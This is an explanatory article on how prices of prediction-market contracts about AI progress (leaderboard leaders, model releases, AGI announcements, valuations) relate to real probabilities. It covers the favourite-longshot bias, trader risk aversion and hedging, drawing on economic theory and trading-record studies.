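# Hedging, risk premia and other distortions in prediction-market prices on AI progress

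## What do people buy when they bet on AI progress?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether a future event will happen. Economists have long liked the idea. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices gather scattered knowledge better than any central planner could, and in 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement recommending prediction markets as an aid to public and private decisions. Google, the CIA and others ran small internal versions. The public exchanges are far bigger, with billions of dollars in monthly turnover according to the magazine Asterisk (2026). Their contracts include bets on AI, such as which company will have the best model at the end of the month, or whether OpenAI will declare that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system as capable as a person). Journalists and investors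 quote these prices as probabilities.

### One contract, two sides

An event contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi, a US exchange, lists one that pays if Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has the top coding model on the public leaderboard LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. In late August 2026 traders were bidding close to 60 cents for it, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026).

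Someone who buys YES at 60 cents gains 40 cents if Anthropic leads on the day and loses her 60 cents if it does not. Another trader has to take the NO side and pay the remaining 40 cents. The exchange holds the full dollar and pays it to whoever is right.

If the buyer thinks Anthropic will win with probability q, her expected gain is q − 0.60 dollars per contract. She makes money on average only if q is above 60%, and the NO side makes money on average only if q is below it. At 60 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 60% has no reason to take either side, which is why the exchanges show the price as a percentage. Gerlacher and Cohen (2026), in *Prediction markets*, a survey for the American Institute for Boys and Men, treat price and probability as the same thing, so a 30-cent contract implies a 30% chance. The press does the same. On 10 October 2026 Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival,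 announced a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told readers that investors in AI infrastructure could not ignore such a figure, but did not explain what would count as a pause.

### Where the price comes from

Traders, not the exchange, set prices by posting offers to buy or sell. The list of open offers is called the order book. A trader who posts an offer is a maker, and one who accepts a posted offer is a taker. Gerlacher and Cohen write that professional firms do most of the making, which is riskier than taking because when news breaks, whoever sees it first can trade against an open offer before the maker withdraws it. Exchanges compensate makers with lower fees. On Kalshi's market in US petrol prices, for instance, takers pay up to 1.75 cents per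 contract and makers up to 0.44 cents, with the highest fees on contracts priced near 50 cents.

Because buying and selling prices differ, "the price" can mean several numbers. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* has seven outcomes for different ranges of the company's value at its stock-market debut, and an eighth for no debut by the end of 2027. On 4 November 2026, YES on the band from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3 cents, so buying both would cost 105.6 cents and return exactly a dollar. Buying NO at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling YES at 62.7 cents. Polymarket's headline gave the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3, which is 65.5%, but further down the page Polymarket put the same band at 68% in one paragraph and 62.8% in another. YES contracts on all eight outcomes, one of which had to happen, cost $1.14 together, while the eight midpoints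 added up to about 101%. A reader who wants a probability from an order book should therefore use the midpoint and ignore differences of two or three points.

### Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus

Kalshi is the largest exchange for event contracts overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. It received its licence in 2020, and in 2024 it won a court case against the CFTC that made election contracts legal. Its customers trade in dollars, and Kalshi calls the trading "a highly speculative activity" in the member agreement it filed with the CFTC. To list a new contract, such an exchange only has to certify to the CFTC that the contract complies with the rules. Gerlacher and Cohen report that prediction markets used to list about five event contracts a year on average, and that they certified about 1,600 in 2025.

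Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency. Its users traded over $27 billion in 2025, compared with $23.8 billion on Kalshi, and it charged no fees on most of its markets that year. It sends American visitors to a separate US site, which must follow the same rules as Kalshi.

Manifold users trade with play-money tokens called mana (Ṁ), and anyone can write a question, which neither Kalshi nor Polymarket allows. Metaculus is a reputation platform with no trading. People submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, and the site combines their forecasts into one.

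### Two ways to score a price

Testing whether prices are good probabilities requires many contracts, because the outcome of one can't show whether its price was right. If Anthropic fails to lead LiveBench on 31 December, a price of 60 cents in August may still have been right, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten.

Prices are calibrated when they match how often contracts pay out. For example, about 30% of the contracts that traded at 30 cents should pay out. Prices move until a contract settles, so the analyst has to choose when to read them. Asterisk's analysis used the midpoint 7, 30 and 90 days before each contract settled.

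The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N contracts with prices p₁ to p_N and outcomes o₁ to o_N,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A price of 70 cents scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Unlike calibration, the Brier score penalises uninformative prices. In a race between ten companies with exactly one winner, a price of 10 cents on each is always perfectly calibrated but carries no information about who will win.

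A modest pricing error has little effect on the Brier score. If an event has a true chance q and its contract trades at p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². If the true chance is 30% and the price is 40 cents, the contract is overpriced by a third. The first term is 0.21, which is the expected score of a perfect forecaster, and the error adds only 0.01. An exchange's prices could therefore be ten points too high across a whole class of contracts and still have a respectable Brier score, so calibration is the better test of whether prices are biased in one direction.

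### What is on offer

Every contract has a resolution source, which is the document, leaderboard or statistic that determines whether the contract pays out. The buyer is betting on what that source will show, which can be quite different from what the contract's title suggests.

**Capability and leaderboards.** Most AI contracts of this kind settle on the Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from the votes of users who compare two models' answers. In Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?*, the winner was the model ranked highest on the overall text leaderboard at noon Eastern time, with "style control" (an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers) switched off. Ties were broken by Arena score, then by alphabetical order of the models' names. Any model not listed when the market opened counted as "Other". The market drew 105 traders and $8,000 in volume, and its favourite stood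 at 83%. A second contract, Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, pays if any model reaches a given score by 11:59 p.m. on 31 December 2026. It has drawn 378 traders and $89,000 in volume. If the leaderboard shut down permanently, this contract would resolve to NO, whereas the June one would have moved to another source, so a YES buyer in the December market is also betting that the leaderboard stays available.

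Among bets on AI progress, the monthly "best AI model" markets get the news coverage. The Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026) wrote on 13 October, in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, that Polymarket's traders gave Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1% for October 2026. Kalshi has terms for a contract on the leaderboard Polymarket uses, but with the check at 10 a.m., so the two exchanges could in principle declare different winners on the same day.

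The companies rank differently on LiveBench. In late August Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led its coding table with 85.99 points, and Google's best model was sixteenth. The terms in Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* rank models by their "Coding Average" and ignore revisions made after expiry. Kalshi listed contracts on nine companies, and all nine YES contracts pay nothing if another company finishes first. This was a real possibility because Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place.

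**Release dates.** Kalshi uses a template with blanks for an organisation, a model and a date. The contract pays if the organisation releases the model to the public after the contract is issued and before the date, and it is settled using the organisation's own releases. These markets can be the busiest in AI. Bets on one OpenAI model came to nearly $10 million late in 2025, according to The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI*. People can still disagree about what counts as "released". Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July. A contract with a June deadline would presumably have paid, even though customers could not depend on access to the model until July.

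**AGI declarations.** Kalshi's contract "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" pays YES if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by 31 December 2029, with OpenAI as the source. The wallet app Solflare reproduces this rule for its customers in its own *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* On 3 April 2026 the prices stood at 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Buyers are betting on an announcement, which OpenAI could withhold after building AGI or make for commercial reasons about a system that most researchers would not call AGI.

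A newer contract, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, covers such an announcement by any company, public or private, before 2031. The announcement must be explicit, so phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" do not qualify. On 8 June 2026 the contract traded at 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Taken as probabilities, these prices imply that if no company has made the announcement before 2029, there is a 19% chance (7 in 36) that one does so during 2029. If none has done so by the end of 2029, the chance for 2030 is only about 7% (2 in 29). It is hard to think of a view of AI progress on which the chance would fall so steeply in a single year, and this is a first hint that something besides belief affects long-dated prices.

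Polymarket's contract of this type for 2025 has already expired. It accepted an announcement by OpenAI or an official representative, with credible reporting as a second source. Polymarket Explorer's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* lists 1,000 traders and $358,000 in volume, and shows late YES trades at a tenth of a cent. A narrower question on Manifold, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, stood at 9% in July 2025 with Ṁ288 in the market. Other Manifold users were betting on when AGI itself would arrive, and in late 2025 they thought it equally likely to come before or after 2036. A headline that compares that date with Kalshi's 44% is comparing two different events.

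Almost no prediction markets cover AI's effects on labour and automation. On 31 August 2026 Webster (2026), in *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*, announced that the payments news service PYMNTS and the exchange Crypto.com were opening a regulated market on how AI affects people and businesses. Kalshi and Polymarket both have busy markets on the US unemployment rate, but that rate changes for many reasons, so a trader who buys "higher unemployment" to bet on automation is also betting on recessions and oil shocks.

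Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation opened in August and had reached $319,365 in trading volume by 4 November. On 13 November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted that Anthropic had set a price range for its shares that valued the company at no more than $1.4 trillion, with trading to start on 19 November. That valuation falls in the $1.25 trillion to $1.50 trillion band, which traders had priced at 6.5%. A jump in the shares on the first day could still move the company into a higher band.

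Kalshi also sells contracts on the price of computing power. Each pays if the hourly rent for a graphics processor (GPU, the chip that trains and runs most AI models) exceeds a threshold on an index kept by a firm called Ornn. Quantcha's *The Options Story for Prediction Markets Just Snapped Into Focus* explains how to read a ladder of such thresholds. Suppose "$5.00 or more" trades at 40 cents and "$5.50 or more" at 25 cents. The 15-cent difference is the price of a bet that the rent will be at least $5.00 but less than $5.50, and enough thresholds give a full distribution of future rents. These contracts settle on a number that matters to businesses whether or not anyone bets on it. That is hardly true of Polymarket's contract on whether "the AI bubble bursts", which depends entirely on how the rule defines a burst. The contract stood at 6% on 10 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket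 puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

### How small these markets are

About 90% of Kalshi's trading volume comes from sport, by Asterisk's count, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up more than 80% of Polymarket's. The magazine found dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in volume on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. That is equal to about 0.05% of the roughly $51 billion traded on the two exchanges in 2025. Traders put $145 million, almost six times as much, into whether the US would ban TikTok. Fortune reported $5.7 billion in bets on the 2026 football World Cup final.

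Reported volume also overstates how much money people stake in all of these markets. Gerlacher and Cohen explain that exchanges count the full one-dollar value of a contract each time it trades, so a customer who spends five cents on a long shot adds a dollar to the total. They cite an estimate that Americans staked about $2 billion on prediction markets in March 2026, a month in which Kalshi alone reported almost $10 billion in sports volume. Prices also depend on fewer people than it seems. In one analysis of Polymarket, 2% of traders accounted for 90% of the volume.

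Some prices in AI markets reflect little or no trading. In late July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed OpenAI at 9 cents in Polymarket's year-end market, on total trading of $194, and DeepSeek at 2 cents with no trades. Two placeholder entries, "Company B" and "Company D", were at 50 cents, also with no trades. The midpoint price is 50 cents when the order book is empty, so a program that collects prices as probabilities would record a 50% chance for each placeholder.

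### Price and probability

Write p for the price of an event contract, as a fraction of a dollar, and q for the physical probability, the real chance that the event happens. Anyone can look up p. Nobody can observe q, and q is what a reader of the news, a company planning its purchases or a government preparing a policy wants to know. The difference between them is

w = p − q

If w averages zero over many contracts, it is noise, and the usual reading of prices is sound. If w tends to have the same sign across a class of contracts, it is a pricing wedge.

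The LiveBench contract shows how large the disagreement can be. While traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic in August, a panel of eight forecasters gave it a median probability of 35.0%, slightly less than the 36.7% they gave OpenAI, and put 9.5% on a company Kalshi had not listed. The panel may have been wrong, and q may have been near 60%. The traders may have been wrong, or too few of them may have been trading for the price to mean much. Traders may also have had reasons to pay that much that had little to do with how likely they thought Anthropic was to win.

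## If nobody were hedging, would the price equal the probability?

Suppose that people trade an event contract only because they disagree about how likely the event is. Nobody is hedging AI shares, bothered by waiting for the payout or trying to manipulate the price. Even then, the price can miss the physical probability for two reasons. It can differ from the traders' average belief, and that average can be wrong. Economists have studied the gap between prices and average beliefs mainly with theory. Trading records contain prices and outcomes but not traders' beliefs, so researchers can use them to measure only the two errors combined.

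### What a price reveals about beliefs

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, found researchers "uncomfortably vague" about what entitles them to call a price a "market probability". He then analyzed a simple case in which traders disagree about the event and each has a fixed budget, whose size is unrelated to the trader's belief. The traders are also risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected gain and not about how much they could lose. A risk-neutral trader stakes her whole budget whenever the price differs from her belief. At a price of 30 cents, someone who puts the chance at 31% and someone who is certain of the event both spend their whole budgets on YES.

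The price then depends only on how much money is on each side. Suppose every trader has one dollar. A share s of them buy YES at price p, and the rest buy NO at 1 − p. Each YES buyer gets 1/p contracts and each NO buyer gets 1/(1 − p). Every YES contract needs a NO contract opposite it, so

s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p), which gives s = p

From a price of 30 cents, we can infer only that 30% of traders put the chance above 30% and the other 70% put it below. If the 70% think the event is impossible and the 30% put its chance just above 30%, the average belief is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the 70% put the chance just below 30% and the other 30% are certain the event will happen, the average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 51%. For any price p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

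In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 stood at 44 cents. By this formula, the average belief could be anywhere from 19% to 69%. In percentage points, the range is widest at 50 cents (25% to 75%) and narrows as the price approaches 0 or 100 cents. At 5 cents it runs from 0.25% to 9.75%, but the upper figure is 39 times the lower.

Traders might also revise their beliefs after seeing the price. Manski found that this makes no difference as long as each trader moves only part of the way towards the price, because nobody then changes sides. But if people with large budgets hold different beliefs from people with small ones, the formula applies to the average dollar instead of the average trader. If traders are risk-averse, the price also depends on how cautious each of them is. Manski suggested that surveys may be a better way to learn what people expect.

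### Traders who stake part of their money

Hardly anyone bets everything on a one-point difference of opinion. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski with a model of risk-averse traders who choose how much to stake. Steven Gjerstad reached related results at about the same time. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's main case is log utility, in which a trader's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so going from $100 to $200 is worth as much to her as going from $200 to $400. The paper also assumes that the event affects her wealth only through the contract, which rules out anyone with a stake in an AI company.

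Write qᵢ for the belief of trader i, to keep it apart from the physical probability q, and yᵢ for her wealth. If she buys x YES contracts at price p, she ends up with yᵢ + x(1 − p) if the event happens and yᵢ − xp if it does not. She chooses x to maximise

qᵢ ln(yᵢ + x(1 − p)) + (1 − qᵢ) ln(yᵢ − xp)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

qᵢ(1 − p)/(yᵢ + x(1 − p)) = (1 − qᵢ)p/(yᵢ − xp)

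and solving for x gives

x = yᵢ(qᵢ − p)/(p(1 − p))

A negative x means she buys NO. Her purchase grows in proportion to her wealth and to the gap between her probability and the price. At a price of 30 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 31% now stakes 1.4% of her wealth, and only a trader who is certain stakes all of it.

The market clears when YES purchases equal NO purchases, so the x's of all traders must add up to zero. The term p(1 − p) is the same for everybody and drops out, which leaves

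Σ yᵢ(qᵢ − p) = 0, so p = Σ yᵢqᵢ / Σ yᵢ

The price is the average belief, with each trader counting in proportion to her wealth.

Take three traders with $120 each who put the chance of an event at 10%, 30% and 80%. The price is 40 cents, the plain average. The optimist buys 200 YES contracts for $80, and the other two buy 150 and 50 NO contracts at 60 cents, for $90 and $30. Now give the optimist four times the wealth, $480. The price becomes (120 × 0.1 + 120 × 0.3 + 480 × 0.8)/720 = 60 cents. She buys 400 YES contracts and the others buy 250 and 150 NO contracts. The price has risen by 20 points although nobody has changed their mind. (If all three staked everything, as Manski's traders do, the price would be 33 cents with equal wealth and 67 cents with the richer optimist.)

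Whether the weighting helps depends on how the traders got their money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that people with a record of good forecasts tend to grow richer. If so, the weighted average should be more accurate than the plain one. But in a market on AI progress, traders may have become wealthy for other reasons. People who made money from the AI boom are probably more optimistic about AI than most, and their money would raise the price whether or not they forecast well.

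Even with no such distortion, the derivation only links the price to what traders believe. For the price to equal the physical probability, their errors also have to cancel out. Wolfers and Zitzewitz get this by treating each belief as a private signal of the true chance plus random noise. That seems reasonable for a football match, but less so for a question like the date of AGI, where traders read the same news and the same few forecasts and could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

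### Bold traders and cautious traders

The result also depends on traders having log utility. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that when traders have equal wealth and the same attitude to risk, the price equals the average belief for every possible spread of beliefs only if they have log utility. Under any other attitude to risk, the price is above or below the average belief for some spreads.

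Economists often measure caution with a coefficient γ, which is 0 for a risk-neutral trader, 1 for log utility and higher for people who dislike risk more. He and Treich considered beliefs spread symmetrically around their average. If that average is below 50%, the price is above the average when traders have γ below 1, and below it when they have γ above 1. Traders with γ below 1 therefore produce a favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes (longshots) cost too much and likely ones (favourites) too little, while those with γ above 1 produce the reverse. The rule can fail when beliefs are lopsided, as it does for the three traders above, whose average belief is 40% but who would set a price of 33 cents if they bet everything.

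For most contracts, the gap between the price and traders' average belief is small. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated prices for beliefs spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, and the gap was usually less than one point. It grew when they doubled the range, and it was largest for contracts priced near zero or a dollar.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked for evidence of how cautious traders are. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public expected him to win. Assuming that traders thought like the public, they worked out which average beliefs could produce both numbers. Every combination of assumptions gave an average between 54% and 59%. They then used a free contest in which about 1,300 players per game gave probabilities for American football results. Prices on a real-money exchange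 were further from 50 cents than the players' average belief was from 50%, which fitted a γ of about 5. Comparing option prices with a survey of American consumers about the stock market gave a best fit of 1 or 2 for γ.

Manski suggested that his assumptions might be a best case for prediction markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call them the worst case, and the evidence on traders' caution supports their view. But if traders are as cautious as these estimates imply, longshots should cost slightly less than the average belief, not more.

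In one of He and Treich's examples, two traders put the chance of an event at 10% and 90%, and one is three times as risk-averse as the other. The price is 25 cents if the less risk-averse trader is the pessimist and 75 cents if she is the optimist, although the average belief is 50% in both cases. Many AI markets have few traders, so their prices can depend heavily on which traders are least risk-averse.

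The second concerns markets with several possible winners, such as which company will have the best model. Suppose two equally cautious traders both give Google a 30% chance. One gives Anthropic 60% and OpenAI 10%, and the other gives Anthropic 10% and OpenAI 60%. With log utility, Google costs 30 cents and the others cost 35 cents each. He and Treich's example uses a different utility function, under which the size of a bet does not depend on wealth. Google then costs 38 cents and the others 31 cents each. Prices in that case follow the geometric average of the beliefs, scaled to add up to a dollar. That average falls as beliefs move apart, so the company the traders agree on gets a larger share. Google's price ends up eight points above the probability both traders give it.

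### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

In theory, then, the gap between price and probability can be large but should ordinarily be small. Checking whether prices match outcomes requires trading records. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They kept contracts with at least $1,000 in trading that had been open for at least 24 hours. For each contract, they took the last price before closing and, where available, the price at 24-hour intervals before that, up to ten days back.

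Contracts with higher prices paid out more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But cheap contracts paid out less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones slightly more often. This is the favourite-longshot bias, which researchers have found in horse-race betting since the 1940s. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

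A small error in the price can mean a large percentage loss on a low-priced contract. The line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data implies that YES contracts at 5 cents paid out about 3.4% of the time and those at 95 cents about 96.5% of the time. Both prices are off by roughly a point and a half, but on average the buyer at 95 cents gains less than 2%, while the buyer at 5 cents loses almost a third of her stake. At 2 cents, overpricing by one point costs the buyer half her stake.

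Kalshi's records also show who posted the offer in each trade (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). Counting every contract equally, takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. Both groups lost money on cheap contracts, and takers bought more of them.

Bürgi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each trader either accepts the best offer at once, as a taker, or posts a better price that may find no buyer, as a maker. People with the strongest opinions don't want to risk missing the trade, so they become takers and pay more. In the version that fits the data, beliefs have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Disagreement alone does not reproduce the losses, because if beliefs were right on average, makers would profit from takers' extreme views, most of all on cheap contracts, where they actually lost.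 The model fits only when the average belief moves about 9% of the way from the truth towards 50%, so that an event with a true chance of 5% gets an average belief of about 9%.

On this account, prices reflect traders' beliefs fairly well, and are wrong mainly because traders overestimate the chances of unlikely events. This is plausible, and psychologists have found the same tendency in laboratory choices. But Bürgi and colleagues chose the model's parameters to fit the returns they wanted to explain, and they had no separate measure of traders' beliefs.

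Fees cause part of the losses on cheap contracts. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan 2023) adds fees to the log-utility market, in which price and probability are equal. Under the formula Kalshi used for takers, 7% of p(1 − p), the fee on a 5-cent contract is a third of a cent. If 5% is the right probability, the buyer loses about 6% of her outlay on average, compared with about a third of 1% for the buyer of a correctly priced 95-cent contract. That is a favourite-longshot pattern in returns, but it is far too small to account for losses of 60%. In Whelan's model, fees push the prices of longshots slightly below their true probability. They also keep out anyone whose belief is within a fee of the price, which excludes the traders with the most accurate beliefs.

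It is odd that traders haven't competed the bias away, since a return of 2.6% in a few days would compound quickly. Bürgi and colleagues offer three reasons. Most of these markets are too small for professional investors. Returns on expensive contracts also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 33%, so the profit may be no more than fair compensation for the risk. Finally, perhaps nobody had noticed the bias.

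The bias did not depend much on trading volume. When Bürgi and colleagues sorted the contracts into fifths by volume, it appeared in every fifth and was only a little stronger in the lowest. It was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024. They also split the sample into financials, climate and weather, crypto, politics, entertainment, economics and "other", and found biased prices in all seven categories, none of which is specific to technology or AI.

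### Polymarket, counted three ways

A larger study of Polymarket is more relevant to AI, but its results are less clear. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million trades, made by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026, to calculate what each purchase would have earned before fees if the buyer had held the contract to the end.

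The result for purchases below 10 cents depends on the averaging method. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, so one event on the best AI model contains a contract for each company. When every dollar counts equally, these buyers lost 19.3%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. When every contract counts equally, they lost 6.3%. When every event counts equally, they gained 4.1%.

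The sign changes because losses were concentrated. Longshot returns tended to be worse in events with many contracts and in events that drew the most longshot money. The typical event has a single contract, and longshots did fine there. Markets on AI leaderboards have one contract for each of several companies, so the averages that show worse longshot returns are probably the better guide to them. The pattern is loose, however, since losses did not rise steadily with the number of contracts.

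Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe have a Tech category, but it covers more than AI and is small, with 3,656 settled contracts and about 1% of the money. The table gives the return on purchases below 10 cents, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Category | Every contract counts equally | Every dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | −19.3% (−47.0 to +8.3) |
| Politics | −16.3% (−23.3 to −9.4) | −46.2% (−68.3 to −24.0) |
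| Crypto | −14.8% (−17.8 to −11.9) | −12.6% (−19.8 to −5.4) |
| Sports | +2.4% (−0.9 to +5.8) | +18.1% (−74.7 to +110.9) |
| Tech | −20.7% (−35.7 to −5.6) | −18.9% (−42.3 to +4.5) |

Buyers of tech longshots lost about a fifth of their money on either count, although one of the two intervals includes zero. That is much less than the 60% lost on Kalshi, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Bürgi and colleagues used one price per contract per day from the last ten days and included takers' fees, while the Polymarket figures cover every purchase at any time and leave out fees.

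The Polymarket records can also help test why longshots are overpriced. One old explanation is that some people enjoy long odds and will pay extra for them, as buyers of lottery tickets do. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots, and these accounts made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases. They lost 22.0% on those purchases, compared with 20.3% for everyone else. If these gamblers were responsible for the bias, their share of the losses should have been much larger than their share of the purchases, and it was not.

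Inexperience does not explain the losses either. When the researchers ranked accounts by experience and split them into five groups, every group lost money on longshots, from 38% for the newest to 22% for the most experienced. Nor do the costs of betting against longshots explain the losses. In some events, Polymarket lets traders use the same dollar to back several rival outcomes, which should make it easier to sell overpriced ones, but longshot losses there were no smaller. Counting every contract equally, traders who accepted a seller's offer lost 31%, while those who posted their own offers lost 3.5%.

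Mistaken beliefs explain the prices better, though not completely. Counting contracts equally, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases at prices from 4 cents to almost 50 cents paid out less often than the price implied, and purchases from 50 to 99 cents paid out more often. That is what one would expect if traders' beliefs lean towards 50%. But people who misjudge small probabilities should make their largest errors at the extremes, and these errors were largest in the middle. Contracts at 35 to 40 cents were almost six points too expensive, and those at 60 to 65 cents about seven points too cheap. Below 4 cents the errors were tiny and changed sign from one price to the next. Sport, which accounts for half of the contracts, shows no consistent bias, although a universal habit of mind should appear there too.

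The cause of the error is still unknown. Sellers may know more than buyers, or the price of a longshot may reflect only the few people keenest to own it. The records can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include traders' beliefs. For someone reading a price, the cause matters less than how the error varies with the price. On Polymarket, an AI contract at 35 cents may be further from the true probability, in percentage points, than one at 5 cents.

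### Subject, time and the Iowa markets

Prices may also mean different things in different subjects and at different distances from the outcome. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured this with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le used log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fitted

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

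If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so longshots cost too much and favourites too little. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

On Kalshi the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before closing to 1.32 for trades more than a month ahead. Politics was the worst-calibrated subject, with a slope of 1.83 a week to a month ahead. At that slope, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last week before the event, but their slope was 1.24 from a week to a month ahead and 1.74 further out. Weather prices were too extreme in the final two days. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that large trades were less well calibrated than small ones, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. Standard models of trading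 predict the opposite, because they assume that large trades carry private information and make prices more accurate. Trade size made little difference in the other subjects, and on Polymarket the difference disappeared once Le accounted for dependence between trades in the same contract.

Le estimates that about half of the variation between these slopes is sampling noise. Le sorted contracts into sport, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, with no group for technology or AI. On Polymarket, technology launches were among the unclassified contracts, which Le left out of the comparison. Le also dropped every trade below 5 cents or above 95 cents.

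In 2013, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found a similar effect of time on an older exchange, InTrade, where longshots were overpriced long before the outcome but not close to it. They attributed this to the delay in payment, which can lower a favourite's price even when traders' beliefs are accurate.

Not all prediction markets show the favourite-longshot bias. The University of Iowa has run small election markets for research since 1988, and according to Bürgi and colleagues, Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz found no such bias in them in a 2019 study. The Iowa markets limited how much each person could stake and charged no fees. Kalshi, which has far more money and no such limits, has so far shown more bias, although economists had hoped that bigger exchanges without stake limits would do even better than Iowa. The Iowa markets and Kalshi differ in their subjects, customers and rules, so nobody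 can say which difference is responsible.

### AI contracts priced under 10 cents

Many AI contracts trade at these prices, because a market on which company has the best model has one or two favourites and a long list of other companies, such as Meta at 3.5 cents in Polymarket's October market. No study has measured the bias for AI contracts alone, so any correction has to rely on data from other subjects. The table shows the probability a 5-cent price would correspond to if AI contracts behaved like those in each of several groups.

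| Group of contracts | Source | Probability behind a 5-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, YES contracts in the last ten days | Bürgi and colleagues, fitted line | 3.4% |
| Polymarket, Tech, below 10 cents | Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, every contract equal | 4.0% |
| Kalshi, more than a month ahead, average of all subjects | Le, slope of 1.32 | 2.0% |
| Kalshi politics, more than a month ahead | Le, slope of 1.73 | 0.6% |
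| Kalshi entertainment, more than a month ahead | Le, slope of 0.96 | 5.6% |

The figures from Le's slopes are only rough, because they leave out the constant a and because 5 cents is at the very edge of the range Le studied. Still, four of the five are below 5%. The Tech figure, the closest match by subject, implies only a small correction. For a contract with months to run, a true chance of 2% to 4% is a fair guess.

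Prices below about 3 cents are even less informative. In the years that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi traded only in whole cents from 1 to 99, so a company with a one-in-a-thousand chance could not trade at less than ten times its probability. Ten such companies would add at least 10 cents to the market's total price, though their combined probability is only 1%. Analysts often correct for this by dividing every price by the total, but that cuts the favourite and the long shots by the same proportion. The evidence suggests taking most of the excess off the long shots.

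How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to know whether Meta is likely to lead the leaderboard next month can safely read 3.5 cents as "very unlikely". An insurer or a government office that multiplies the probability of a rare AI event by the damage it would do needs an accurate probability, and an estimate taken directly from a 5-cent price could be more than double what it should be. Changes in low prices can also mislead. A contract that goes from 2 cents to 4 has doubled in price, but on an exchange that trades in whole cents it has moved only two steps, which may only mean that one more person wanted to buy a long shot.

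## How does hedging move the price of an AI contract?

In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the event affects traders' wealth only through their contracts, but many real buyers have other money at stake. Brian Quintenz, a former CFTC commissioner, described one such buyer in Fortune (2026). Tim Arrowsmith, a goat herder in northern California, faced labour costs that would more than triple because a state wage exemption had run out. No insurer would cover him. He paid $50,000 for a Kalshi contract that pays him $500,000 if the state does not fix the rule by 1 October 2026.

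Arrowsmith paid 10 cents per dollar of cover. This could have been sensible even if he thought the event had a 7% chance, because the money would arrive just when he needed it. Enough hedging demand of this kind moves a contract's price away from the probability of the event.

### What a dollar is worth

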